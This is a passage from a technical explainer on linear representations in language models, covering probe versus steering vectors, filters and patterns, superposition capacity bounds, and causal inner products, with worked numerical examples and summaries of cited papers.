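In the cat example, we could double the second coordinate of every activation vector, so that (5, 3) becomes (5, 6). The representation vector for happiness changes from (1, 1) to (1, 2). The cat probe vector changes from (1, −1) to (1, −½), and still gives 5 − 3 = 2. If we had doubled its second coordinate too, it would have given 5 − 12 = −7.

A shopping basket and a price list are related in the same way. The basket holds amounts in kilograms, and the list gives prices per kilogram. Switching to grams multiplies the amounts by 1,000 and divides the prices by 1,000, so the bill stays the same. It makes no sense to add the basket to the price list, even though both may be lists of two numbers.

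In code, representation vectors and probe vectors are both arrays of *d* numbers. Yao and colleagues argue that this is why researchers often treat them as interchangeable, for example by adding a probe's weights to the activations. They prove that, in two or more dimensions, only one rule for turning probe vectors into representation vectors is consistent under every invertible change of coordinates, and that rule is useless because it turns every probe vector into zero.

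Converting a probe vector into a steering vector, or the reverse, requires an inner product, a way of measuring lengths and angles. The ordinary dot product is one choice, and with it we convert by copying the numbers. This is consistent as long as we only rotate or reflect the coordinates. If we also allow uniform rescaling, copying still gives a consistent direction, but not a consistent length. It can therefore make sense to compare a probe vector and a steering vector by cosine similarity once we have chosen an inner product. Adding the probe vector to the activations requires a consistent length as well, because the length affects the result.

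The model's behaviour doesn't determine which geometry to use for the residual stream, at least if we ignore the rescaling step, because we can change the stream's coordinates and adjust the weights so that the outputs stay the same. In our example, doubling the second coordinate reduces the angle between the cat feature's two vectors from 45 degrees to about 27, and other coordinates would make the vectors coincide.

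The same problem affects the inside of attention. An attention head decides how much one position should take from another by computing the dot product of a *query* vector from the first and a *key* vector from the second. If we multiply all the queries by a matrix and all the keys by its inverse transpose, every dot product stays the same. Cosine similarities between keys generally do not. Yao and colleagues point out that a method called KeyDiff uses these similarities to choose which tokens to drop from a model's memory. It could therefore drop different tokens from two sets of weights that compute exactly the same function. (A common way of encoding positions restricts which matrices we can use, but doesn't remove the problem.)

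Yao and colleagues accept that training produces one particular set of weights, whose angles and lengths are real. But they argue that these measurements describe only that set of weights, and that anyone who wants to draw a more general conclusion has to show that the geometry is stable across training runs.

The two rules also matter in practice when researchers move vectors between models. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) worked with versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma. For each pair of models, A and B, they used neutral text to fit one linear map from A's activations to B's and another from B's to A's. A steering vector from A is a change in A's activations, so the A-to-B map applies to it directly. To use A's probe on B, we instead map B's activations into A's space and take their dot product with the probe vector, which amounts to multiplying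 the probe vector by the transpose of the B-to-A map.

For truthfulness and sentiment, the transferred probes kept 81 to 91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probes. Transferred steering vectors kept 44 to 93% of the effect of the target's own vectors. Some of that loss may come from the maps, which fit the test texts worse than neutral text. Sadeghi and Becker found that each kind of vector transfers well only under its own rule.

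### Filters and patterns

Neuroscientists ran into the same problem with brain recordings. An electrode on the scalp picks up signals from different parts of the brain and from other sources, such as the heartbeat. To find out where a signal comes from, researchers often trained a classifier to detect it and then looked at which electrodes had large weights.

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, warned that this can give the wrong answer. Their *filter*, the vector that extracts a signal, corresponds to the probe vector. Their *activation pattern*, the vector that describes how strongly the signal appears at each electrode, corresponds to the representation vector.

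Their simplest example has the same numbers as ours. One electrode records the signal plus the heartbeat, and another records only the heartbeat. The signal's pattern is (1, 0) and the heartbeat's is (1, 1), so the best filter for the signal is (1, −1). This filter gives the second electrode as much weight as the first, although the signal never reaches the second electrode. A surgeon who used the filter to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

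The misleading weight can be the larger one. In another example, two conditions differ on average only in the first channel. That channel's correlation with the correct label is 0.83, while the second channel's is 0.04. The best linear classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first and reaches a correlation of 0.92, because the second channel helps cancel noise in the first. Haufe and colleagues explain that a filter has to amplify the signal and suppress everything else. The pattern is the best vector for amplifying the signal, but suppressing strong noise usually requires a different direction.

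They also give a formula for getting from one to the other. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the activations, which records how much each pair of coordinates varies together. For a single filter *b*, the pattern is

$$a = \frac{\Sigma b}{b^\top \Sigma b}.$$

Each number in the pattern *a* is the average change in the corresponding coordinate when the filter's output goes up by 1. If the coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the filter and the pattern point in the same direction.

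We can check this on the cat example. If the cat and happy strengths both have a variance of 1 and are uncorrelated, then

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma\, b_{\text{cat}} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 - 1 \\ 1 - 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The denominator is 1, so the formula recovers $a_{\text{cat}}$ exactly.

When features are correlated, the formula no longer gives $a_{\text{cat}}$ alone. If texts about cats tend to be happy, with a correlation of 0.5, it gives (1.5, 0.5), which is $a_{\text{cat}}$ plus half of $a_{\text{happy}}$. This correctly describes how the activations differ, on average, between texts with more and less cat content, but adding it to the activations would also make the text happier. Haufe and colleagues have a version for several filters at once that corrects for such correlations, but it requires a good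 filter for every correlated feature. They caution that the patterns are only as good as the filters we start from.

For a yes-or-no feature, we can estimate the pattern more simply by averaging the activations of the inputs that have the feature and subtracting the average for those that don't. Sadeghi and Becker show that applying the covariance formula to the standard optimal linear classifier, Fisher's discriminant, gives exactly the direction of this difference. The difference has the same weakness, since it includes any other features that tend to differ between the two groups.

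Filter and pattern also differ in probes trained on language models. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, copied activation vectors from a model's step-by-step reasoning into a run where the model had to answer immediately. They then trained linear probes to predict which vectors would lead to the right answer. The probe weights did not point along the difference between the successful and unsuccessful vectors, because a classifier's weights also cancel noise, so Mehrafarin and Konstas built their steering vectors from averages instead.

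### What "linear" should mean

So far, each feature has had a single representation vector. The 2022 definition by Elhage and colleagues assumed this too, as it called a representation linear if "features correspond to directions in activation space". In a July 2024 note published by Anthropic, Chris Olah wrote that this definition had mixed up two claims. One is that features are one-dimensional. The other is that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense, which requires two properties:

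- *Composition as addition*: the activations for several features together are the sum of what each contributes by itself.
- *Intensity as scaling*: making a feature stronger multiplies its contribution by a number, without changing its direction.

In the cat example, a cat strength of 2 contributes (2, 0) and a happy strength of 3 contributes (3, 3). Together they give (5, 3), as composition as addition requires. Doubling the happy strength turns (3, 3) into (6, 6), as intensity as scaling requires. If mild happiness contributed (1, 1) and strong happiness (1, 4), scaling would fail. (Olah allows for a constant offset, so that "no features" need not be at the origin.)

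Olah considers these two properties much more important than one-dimensionality. A feature that needs a plane or a curve can still add and scale, and Olah expects most interpretability research could adapt to such features with little change. If addition or scaling failed, researchers would have to rethink basic questions, such as how to interpret a network's weights.

Neither property guarantees that we can read a feature with a dot product. The "formal" feature above adds and scales, but has no clean probe vector. Olah considered adding a third condition, that a linear function can recover a feature's intensity up to some noise, but was unsure how to formalise it or whether it belonged in the definition. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng's linear accessibility is one way to state this condition.

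### Who chases whom

Composition as addition has a problem with relations. If the activations for "the dog chases the cat" are the sum of vectors for "dog", "chases" and "cat", then "the cat chases the dog" has the same activations, because the order of a sum doesn't matter. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, give the example of a duck perched on a capybara and a capybara perched on a duck. In 1988, the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn used the difficulty of representing such relations to argue that neural networks were inherently limited.

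A network could avoid the problem by giving "dog chases cat" its own representation vector. "Dog chases cat" is a function of the text, so it counts as a feature. But 1,000 animals form about a million ordered pairs, so the network would need about a million vectors for chasing alone. Wattenberg and Viégas survey more efficient ways for a network to *bind* features together.

**Matrices.** A network could multiply the vector for the chaser by one matrix and the vector for the chased animal by another, then add the results:

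$$r = A x + B y.$$

Suppose "dog" is (1, 0) and "cat" is (0, 1). Let the matrix *A* copy the subject's vector into the first two of four coordinates, and let *B* copy the object's vector into the last two. Adding the results gives (1, 0, 0, 1) for "dog chases cat" and (0, 1, 1, 0) for "cat chases dog". In a large space, the matrices don't have to use separate coordinates. If they are random rotations, $A v_{\text{dog}}$ and $B v_{\text{dog}}$ will be nearly orthogonal, and we can read each with a dot product. The layer then has to hold twice as many vectors, which increases interference.

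This is still a linear representation, but its features are "dog as chaser" and "dog as chased" rather than just "dog". Wattenberg and Viégas call such duplicates *echo features*. They think transformers could easily produce them, since attention takes a vector from one position, multiplies it by a matrix and adds the result at another position.

Echo features could be another reason why reading and writing need different vectors. Wattenberg and Viégas imagine a layer that adds information about the previous token to each position, so that $t_i$ becomes $t_i + A t_{i-1}$. If $v_{\text{tox}}$ marks toxic words, then its echo, $A v_{\text{tox}}$, marks positions just after a toxic word. A probe trained on the last word of each prompt, which may be harmless, could learn $A v_{\text{tox}}$. This vector may predict toxic output well, but if the model relies more on whether the current word is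 toxic, subtracting it will have little effect, and the best steering vector will be some mixture of $v_{\text{tox}}$ and $A v_{\text{tox}}$. Wattenberg and Viégas present this mechanism as plausible but unconfirmed.

**Outer products.** Binding with two matrices fails when one vector has to represent two chases. If a dog chases a cat and a cow chases a pig, the sum records the two chasers and the two chased animals, but not which animal chased which. The outer product $xy^\top$, a table with every product of a number from *x* and a number from *y*, preserves the pairing. Each chase gets its own table, with the chaser's vector as *x* and the chased animal's as *y*. If the animal vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, multiplying the sum of the two tables by the vector for "cat" gives the vector for "dog".

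*Tensor product representations* use this operation to bind contents, called fillers, to positions in a structure, called roles. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives the example of the sequence 2, 1, 7, which consists of the pairs (2, first), (1, second) and (7, third). The representation is the sum of the three pairs' outer products. To recover the filler in role *j*, we multiply the representation by an "unbinding" vector $u_j$, which has a dot product of 1 with the vector for role *j* and 0 with every other role vector. Role vectors and unbinding vectors are therefore related in the same way as representation vectors and perfect probe vectors.

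The drawback is that the outer product of two vectors with 4,096 numbers each has almost 17 million numbers, so a network would have to compress it. Every pair of features could also form a new feature, and many pairs would be too rare for researchers to discover from data. Evidence that real networks work this way is mixed. Wattenberg and Viégas cite a largely negative study of CLIP, a model that links images and text, and some positive signs in recurrent networks, an older kind of language model.

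A transformer has a separate activation vector for each token, so it doesn't have to fit a whole relation into one vector. To link "cat" to "dog", the vector for "cat" could include a pointer to the position of "dog", or both vectors could contain the same arbitrary label, like a shared ID number in a database. Wattenberg and Viégas cite research suggesting that language models use both methods.

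*Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) examines how models look up such bindings. Suppose a model reads that Ann likes tea and Ben likes jam, and is then asked what Ben likes. On the prevailing view, the model determines that Ben is in the second group and retrieves the item from that group. The paper proposes two alternatives. In the *lexical* mechanism, the model retrieves the item from whichever group contains "Ben". In the *reflexive* mechanism, it uses a pointer that comes from "jam" and leads back to "jam", which works only if that word is in the text.

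Labels are particularly hard to find with methods that look for features as directions. For two tokens to be bound, their labels only need to be close to each other and far from other labels in the same text. The label that joins the dog to the cat could differ in every text, so a probe trained on many texts may find no consistent direction, even though the model represents who is chasing whom.

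## How many features fit in one layer

The layer that stored "cat", "happy" and "formal" held three features in two dimensions, which is a small example of superposition. Language models probably need superposition on a large scale, because far more than a few thousand properties of a text can help predict how it continues.

Different combinations of features can produce the same activations. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with colours. Suppose a two-dimensional layer represents red, green and blue with three vectors of length 1, each 120 degrees from the others, and red is (1, 0). A dark red with strengths (⅓, 0, 0) has the activation vector (⅓, 0). A salmon colour with strengths (1, ⅔, ⅔) has the same activation vector, because its green and blue parts cancel two thirds of the red. Later layers therefore could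 not distinguish the two colours.

If no colour mixes more than two of the three primaries, every point in the plane stands for exactly one colour. The layer then can't represent white or salmon, which mix all three. Text features are sparse in a similar way. Very few texts are in French and about both cats and tax forms, so such features can share dimensions in a layer and will seldom be confused.

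### Toy networks

Elhage and colleagues tested whether training produces superposition in small networks whose features they chose themselves. The input is a list of *m* feature strengths $x_i$. Each is 0 with probability *S* (the sparsity) and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network squeezes this list into *d* numbers, with *d* smaller than *m*, and then tries to rebuild it:

$$h = \sum_j x_j a_j, \qquad \hat{x}_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(a_i \cdot h + c_i).$$

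The model uses the same vector $a_i$ to write and read feature *i*, and $c_i$ is a constant called a bias. Training adjusts the vectors and biases to minimise the squared errors $(x_i - \hat{x}_i)^2$, each weighted by an importance $I_i$.

Without the ReLU, superposition never pays. In a closely related linear network, training minimises roughly

$$\sum_i I_i\,(1 - \|a_i\|^2)^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} I_j\,(a_j \cdot a_i)^2.$$

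The first sum rewards the network for storing a feature with a vector of length 1. The second penalises pairs of vectors that are not orthogonal, and this penalty always outweighs the gain from an extra feature. The best linear network therefore stores the *d* most important features orthogonally and drops the rest.

The ReLU changes this because it turns negative readings into zero. For example, two features can share one dimension with $a_1 = 1$ and $a_2 = -1$ (an *antipodal pair*). If only the first is present, with strength 0.8, then *h* is 0.8 and the two readings are 0.8 and −0.8. The ReLU turns these into 0.8 and 0, which are the correct strengths. If the strengths are 0.8 and 0.3, they partly cancel and the network outputs 0.5 and 0. But if each feature is independently present in 10% of inputs, both are present in only 1%, so storing the second feature helps in many more cases than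 it hurts.

The trained networks followed this logic. With five features of different importance and two dimensions, Elhage and colleagues found three arrangements:

- When every feature was always present, the network gave the two most important features a dimension each and ignored the others.
- At 80% sparsity, it stored four features as two antipodal pairs.
- At 90% sparsity, it stored all five as a pentagon.

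Neighbouring vectors in a pentagon are only 72 degrees apart, so each feature slightly raises its neighbours' readings. The network learned negative biases, which push these small false readings below zero. The biases also lower the true readings, so the network learned longer vectors to compensate.

The arrangement can change abruptly. With two features and one dimension, changes in the features' sparsity and relative importance made the best solution jump between ignoring a feature, giving it the whole dimension, and storing both features as a pair.

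Elhage and colleagues then trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, and measured what share of a dimension each feature had:

$$D_i = \frac{\|a_i\|^2}{\sum_j (\hat{a}_i \cdot a_j)^2},$$

where $\hat{a}_i$ is $a_i$ scaled to length 1. Each member of an antipodal pair gets 1/(1 + 1) = ½. The shares clustered at a few fractions, which correspond to regular shapes:

| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Share |
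|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | ¾ |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | ⅔ |
| Antipodal pair | 2 | 1 | ½ |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | ⅖ |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | ⅜ |

Several of these shapes also solve the Thomson problem in physics, the problem of how mutually repelling electrons arrange themselves on a sphere. A large network combines many small shapes in orthogonal subspaces, so features in different shapes don't interfere with each other.

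Correlations between features also affected their directions. Networks tended to put features that occur together at right angles, and features that never occur together in opposite directions. When there was too little space to represent two correlated features separately, the network could use one direction to represent their sum. Elhage and colleagues thought the geometry might be "too elegant to be true" and at least partly peculiar to their toy model.

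### Three bounds

We can also ask what is possible in principle. Let a layer have *d* dimensions and *m* features, of which at most *k* are present in any input. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng assume linear representation and compare two ways of recovering the strengths. Up to constant factors, the number of dimensions is as follows:

| Reading method | Dimensions | Status |
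|---|---|---|
| Any method | *k* log(*m*/*k*) | Sufficient |
| Dot products | *k*² log *m* | Sufficient |
| Dot products | (*k*²/log *k*) log(*m*/*k*) | Necessary |

The first row comes from *compressed sensing*, a field of mathematics about reconstructing sparse signals from few measurements. Many lists of feature strengths could produce the same activation vector. Compressed sensing picks the list with the smallest sum of absolute values, which is exactly the right list if the representation vectors are suitable. But this method has to compute all the strengths together, which a neuron that takes one dot product can't do. The other two rows are Garg, Kleinberg and Peng's results. They show that if features must be read with dot products, the number of dimensions needed grows with roughly the square of *k*.

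In all three rows the number of features appears only inside a logarithm, so the number that fit can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

### Why k² log m dimensions are enough

Proving the second row requires finding vectors for which every reading is within ε of the true strength when strengths lie between −1 and 1.

**Step 1: small overlaps are enough.** Use the same vector $a_i$, of length 1, to write and read feature *i*. The reading is then

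$$a_i \cdot \sum_j z_j a_j = z_i + \sum_{j \neq i} z_j\,(a_i \cdot a_j).$$

The last sum is the interference, and at most *k* of its terms are nonzero. If every pair of vectors has a dot product smaller than μ in absolute value, the interference is less than *k*μ, so choosing μ = ε/*k* keeps it below ε.

**Step 2: random vectors have small overlaps.** Choose each coordinate of each vector by flipping a coin between $+1/\sqrt{d}$ and $-1/\sqrt{d}$. Every vector then has length exactly 1, and the dot product of two different vectors is the average of *d* random signs. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far such an average strays from zero, gives

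$$\Pr\big(|a_i \cdot a_j| \ge \mu\big) \le 2e^{-d\mu^2/2}.$$

**Step 3: add up the risks.** There are fewer than *m*²/2 pairs, so the probability that any pair at all has too large an overlap is at most $m^2 e^{-d\mu^2/2}$. This is no more than δ if

$$d = \frac{2}{\mu^2}\,(2\ln m - \ln \delta).$$

For any δ below 1, some choice of coin flips therefore works. Substituting μ = ε/*k* gives a number of dimensions proportional to *k*² log *m*, which completes the proof.

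For example, let *k* = 10, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01. An error below 0.5 is just small enough to tell whether a yes-or-no feature is present. These values give μ = 0.05 and 2/μ² = 800. A million features then require 800 × (27.6 + 4.6), or about 26,000 dimensions, and a billion require about 37,000, only 43% more. Doubling *k* to 20 quadruples the number of dimensions needed, to about 103,000 for a million features.

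### Why roughly k² are necessary

No other arrangement can do much better. Features with overlapping representation vectors can still be perfectly readable, as "cat" and "happy" were, so proving this limit requires more than showing that too many vectors in too small a space must overlap.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng therefore look at the *m* × *m* table of dot products $b_i \cdot a_j$ between probe vectors and representation vectors. Its diagonal entries must be close to 1. Its rank, the number of linearly independent rows, is at most *d*, because the vectors have only *d* coordinates. A theorem by Noga Alon implies that a table with large diagonal entries and a low rank must have a large entry off the diagonal.

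One large entry is not enough for a contradiction, so they apply the theorem to every sufficiently large group of features. If *d* is too small, each group contains an interfering pair, with a dot product above ε/*k*. Turán's theorem, a result about networks of points and links, then shows that interfering pairs must be common, so common that some probe vector overlaps with 2*k* other features. At least *k* of these overlaps have the same sign. An input with exactly those *k* features pushes the reading off by more than ε. (The proof needs *m* to be greater than 5*k*³/ε², which is 20,000 in our example.)

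Adding a bias followed by a ReLU doesn't change this bound. Both preserve the order of the readings, so if a neuron could separate inputs with a feature from inputs without it, a plain dot product and a threshold could too.

### Typical inputs are much easier

These bounds allow for the worst possible combination of *k* features, but most combinations cause far less interference. Ivanitskiy and colleagues give an example with 50 vectors in 25 dimensions, where every two vectors have a dot product of 1/7 or −1/7. If *k* features are present with strength 1, the reading for an absent feature can be as high as *k*/7, and the reading for a present one as low as 1 − (*k* − 1)/7. With three features, these limits are 3/7 and 5/7, so a threshold between them always works. With four, both limits are 4/7, and no threshold works for every combination. Yet in one of their illustrations, six features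 are correctly identified with the same vectors, because the positive and negative overlaps largely cancel.

Interference between random vectors also partly cancels. The dot product of two random vectors of length 1 is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$, and is as likely to be positive as negative. Adding *k* of these dot products is like taking *k* random steps forwards or backwards, which typically ends about $\sqrt{k}$ steps from the start, so the typical interference is about $\sqrt{k/d}$. With 10 features present, this is about 0.02 in 26,000 dimensions, where the proof above allowed for up to 0.5, and about 0.05 in 4,096 dimensions.

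In *The Ball and the Box*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) calculate how many dimensions are needed if both the vectors and the set of present features are random. With a threshold halfway between absent and present, about 8*k* ln *m* dimensions are enough to read every yes-or-no feature correctly with high probability. This number grows in proportion to *k* rather than *k*². For a million features and *k* = 10, it is about 1,100 instead of 26,000, although the formula is exact only in the limit of large *k*. A layer with 4,096 dimensions could handle about 37 random features at once out of a million, whereas the worst-case proof covers only about four.

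Features of real text occur together in regular ways rather than at random. If language models separate correlated features as the toy networks did, ordinary text could cause less interference than random combinations of features. Someone trying to fool a model, however, could search for combinations that cause a lot of interference. Elhage and colleagues report preliminary evidence that superposition is linked to adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes chosen to cause mistakes.

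### What trained networks reach

The proofs show that good arrangements exist, but not that training finds them. The best evidence so far on what training finds comes from larger toy networks. *Emergent phases of superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) used Elhage and colleagues' set-up with 10,000 equally important features, of which 50 were present on average. In narrow networks, some features had vectors of ordinary length and the rest had vectors of almost zero length, even though nothing in the data distinguished them. Wider networks stored more features, until at a critical width they stored them all.

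This critical width grows roughly as *k* log(*m*/*k*), where *k* is now the average number of features present. Guo and colleagues explain it as a balance between the fixed error from ignoring a feature and the interference from storing it, which shrinks as the network gets wider. The result has the same form as the compressed-sensing bound, but some error remains above the critical width, so the network doesn't recover every strength accurately. This error falls only in inverse proportion to the width. When some features were more common than others, the network gave the common ones more space and represented the rare ones last. A language model could therefore lack many rare features even if its layers had room for them in principle.

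*Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026) estimates how many nearly orthogonal directions fit in real language models. For Llama 2 7B, which has 4,096 dimensions, the estimate is about 40 million. The method measures the cosine similarities between the model's token embeddings and treats their mean plus two standard deviations, 0.0645, as the largest acceptable overlap. It then estimates how many vectors could fit within that limit.

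There are good reasons to doubt Guha's conclusion that training packs vectors far more efficiently than chance. It rests on a standard formula for random vectors, with a constant that Guha fitted to simulations, which allows only 277 directions at this tolerance, while the model has 32,000 token embeddings. But the formula limits the *largest* overlap between any two vectors, and many pairs of embeddings exceed the tolerance, which is only two standard deviations. Random vectors would fail the same test. Their similarities have a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$, so the tolerance would be $2/\sqrt{d}$, and the formula would allow about four directions, however many vectors we started with. The formula also comes from the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma, which guarantees that a certain number of vectors will fit but doesn't rule out more.

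Guha replaced it with a formula fitted to sets of vectors optimised by computer to overlap as little as possible. The largest set had 32,000 vectors, so the estimate of 40 million extrapolates by a factor of more than a thousand. The estimate also doesn't account for how many features are present at once. Eight overlaps of 0.0645 can add up to more than 0.5, enough to make an absent feature look present. Guha acknowledges that features may not have the same tolerance as the embeddings, and that the absolute numbers are unreliable because they are so sensitive to the tolerance. With 8,192 dimensions, raising it from 0.05 to 0.09 increases the estimate from 240 million to 200 trillion. Guha recommends using the measure only to compare models.

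### Computing with stored features

A network also has to use the features it stores. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng point out that a layer may make an exponential number of features readable, but the next layer computes only as many dot products as it has neurons. If each neuron computed one new feature, the number of neurons would limit how many new features the layer could compute.

Several computations can also share the same neurons. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks that computed the absolute values of more features than they had neurons. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) constructed a single layer that takes yes-or-no features in superposition and computes the logical ANDs of pairs, such as "in French *and* about cats". The layer has many more of these outputs than neurons.

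One way to do this is to connect each neuron to a random subset of the features and have it output ReLU(*s* − 1), where *s* is the number of features in its subset that are present. The neuron outputs 0 if at most one is present and 1 if two are. We can't tell from one neuron which two are present, because any pair in its subset would activate it. But the average of all the neurons connected to both "French" and "cats" is close to 1 when both are present and close to 0 otherwise, as long as few other features are present. Each neuron is included in the averages for many different pairs, so it helps to compute many ANDs.

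There are limits to this sharing, and Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved the first lower bounds on it. A simple count shows why computing must eventually cost more than storing. Suppose that a layer should be able to move *m* features to new directions in any order we like. There are *m*! possible orders, so its weights have to hold at least log₂(*m*!) bits. With a single *d* × *d* matrix of 16-bit weights, a billion features require *d* to be at least 42,000, and a trillion require about 1.5 million. By the earlier formula, merely storing a trillion features takes about 48,000 dimensions. (Rules with some regularity need fewer bits, so this applies only to arbitrary ones.)

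Li and colleagues compare the two tasks in *The Ball and the Box*. With random vectors and *m* = *k*⁴ features, reading all the individual features takes about 18*k* ln *k* dimensions. Reading all their pairwise ANDs, each with one dot product and a threshold, takes about 50*k* ln *k*. These figures count only the width of the layer that stores the inputs. Each AND still gets its own neuron, so computing all the pairwise ANDs of a million features takes about 500 billion neurons.

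The outputs also take up space. If 10 features are present, all 45 of their pairwise ANDs are too, and 100 features give 4,950. A layer that stored every AND would soon lose the sparsity that makes superposition work, so a network can compute only a small selection of the possible combinations of its stored features.

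## Concepts defined by contrasting pairs

To look for a concept in a real model, we need to know what it means to change only that concept. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, use pairs of words such as "king" and "queen" or "actor" and "actress", which differ in gender. They define a concept as whatever varies within a set of such *counterfactual pairs*. The concept concerns the word the model is about to produce, not the text so far.

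Two concepts are *causally separable* if we can vary each one freely while holding the other fixed. Gender and language are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English/French and French/German are not separable, because both depend on whether a word is French.

### Three meanings of "linear"

Let *h* be the activation vector after the last layer and γ(*y*) the unembedding vector of token *y*, so the token's logit is *h* · γ(*y*). Park, Choe and Veitch distinguish three things people mean when they call a concept *W* linear.

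The *subspace* notion is that all the concept's pairs differ along one direction:

$$\gamma(y_1) - \gamma(y_0) = \alpha\, b_W,$$

where α is positive and may vary from pair to pair.

The *measurement* notion is that a linear probe can read the concept from *h*. This follows from the subspace notion. In a softmax model, the log-odds between two tokens is the difference between their logits, so

$$\log \frac{P(\text{queen})}{P(\text{king})} = h \cdot \big(\gamma(\text{queen}) - \gamma(\text{king})\big) = \alpha\, h \cdot b_W.$$

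The direction that the pairs share is therefore also a probe vector.

The *intervention* notion is that adding some vector $a_W$ to *h* makes female words more likely relative to male ones, without changing the odds for any causally separable concept *Z*. By the same formula, adding $a_W$ changes the log-odds of a pair for *Z* in proportion to $a_W \cdot b_Z$. So we need

$$a_W \cdot b_W > 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad a_W \cdot b_Z = 0.$$

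These are essentially the conditions that link representation vectors and probe vectors. Park, Choe and Veitch prove that these conditions determine the direction of $a_W$ if there are enough separable concepts to span the space.

For example, suppose that a two-dimensional model has these unembedding vectors:

| Token | Vector |
|---|---|
| king | (0, 0) |
| queen | (1, 0) |
| roi | (1, 1) |
| reine | (2, 1) |

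Both gender pairs differ by (1, 0), and both language pairs differ by (1, 1). Adding (1, 0) to *h* raises the log-odds of both "queen" and "roi" over "king" by 1, so it changes language as well as gender. Adding (1, −1) instead changes only gender.

### An inner product from the vocabulary

Finding $a_W$ this way requires a list of all the other concepts. With the right inner product, we could compute it from $b_W$ alone.

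The ordinary dot product between unembedding vectors is an arbitrary choice, because the model's predictions don't determine it. As with queries and keys in attention, we can multiply every γ(*y*) by an invertible matrix and *h* by its inverse transpose without changing the logits. We can also add the same vector to every γ(*y*), which shifts all the logits equally, and the softmax cancels the shift. Either change can alter the angles between unembedding vectors.

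Park, Choe and Veitch instead choose an inner product based on which concepts are causally separable. A *causal inner product* has the form $b^\top M b'$, where *M* is a symmetric positive definite matrix, and equals zero whenever *b* and *b'* belong to causally separable concepts. The vector $M b_W$ therefore has a dot product of zero with $b_Z$ for every concept *Z* that is causally separable from *W*, and a positive dot product with $b_W$. These are the two conditions above, so multiplying by *M* turns the measuring vector into the intervening vector.

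To find *M*, they assume that if we pick a token from the vocabulary at random, its values for separable concepts are uncorrelated. Knowing that a token is French, for instance, should not help to predict whether it is female. This doesn't quite determine *M*, since it leaves one positive number free for each concept. Setting all these numbers to 1 gives the inverse covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors, and

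$$a_W = \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\, b_W.$$

In the example, the four tokens cover every combination once, so the assumption holds exactly:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma) = \frac14\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 \\ -4 \end{pmatrix},$$

which points along (1, −1), as it should.

Yao and colleagues proved that no fixed rule for converting probe vectors works in all coordinates. That result doesn't apply to this formula because the covariance matrix changes with the coordinates. However, the formula relies on an assumption about a list of tokens that gives rare fragments the same weight as common words.

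An equivalent method is *whitening*, which subtracts the average unembedding vector from each unembedding vector and multiplies the result by $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1/2}$. After whitening, the ordinary dot product is the causal inner product, and each concept's measuring and intervening vectors point in the same direction.

### Twenty-seven concepts in LLaMA-2

Park, Choe and Veitch tested 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 7B, using 4 to 63 word pairs for each. Most were grammatical changes and word relations of the kind in the BATS analogy test, and the rest included four pairs of languages. Each word in a pair had to be a single token, which ruled out "princess" because the model splits it into "prin" and "cess".

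For each word pair, "The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" estimated the concept's direction from the other pairs and checked whether the left-out pair pointed the same way. In 26 of the 27 concepts, the pairs matched the direction much better than random word pairs did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part, such as "bus" and "seats". Older word vectors had also done badly on part-whole relations in BATS, a test set of word analogies.

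Under the estimated causal inner product, most concepts were nearly orthogonal. Most of the exceptions made sense. For example, verb forms overlapped with other verb forms, and capitalisation overlapped with language pairs that have different capitalisation rules.

In a test of measurement on whole passages, the French/Spanish direction, which came from 35 word pairs, separated random French and Spanish Wikipedia text, while the male/female direction did not. This is better evidence than the word pairs alone, because the algebra doesn't guarantee that a direction from a word list will classify running text.

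In the steering experiments, adding $a_W$ for male/female raised the odds of "queen" over "king" and left the odds of "King" over "king" about the same. But adding a vector after the last layer changes the log-odds between two tokens by the same amount in every context, so this result tests only the unembedding vectors. The ranking of the whole vocabulary depends on the context, though. After "Long live the", "queen" became the most likely next word and "king" dropped out of the top five. After "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", the strongest intervention put "woman" first and "queen" second.

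Under the causal inner product, most separable concepts were nearly orthogonal in both LLaMA-2 and Gemma-2B. With the ordinary dot product, this was true in LLaMA-2 but not in Gemma-2B.

A single conversion for all contexts may still be too crude. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, argue that two activation vectors should count as close if they lead to similar predictions. Let φ(*h*) be the average of the unembedding vectors, weighted by the probabilities that the model gives each token. Their method, *dual steering*, looks for new activations *h'* such that

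$$\varphi(h') = \varphi(h) + t\,b_W.$$

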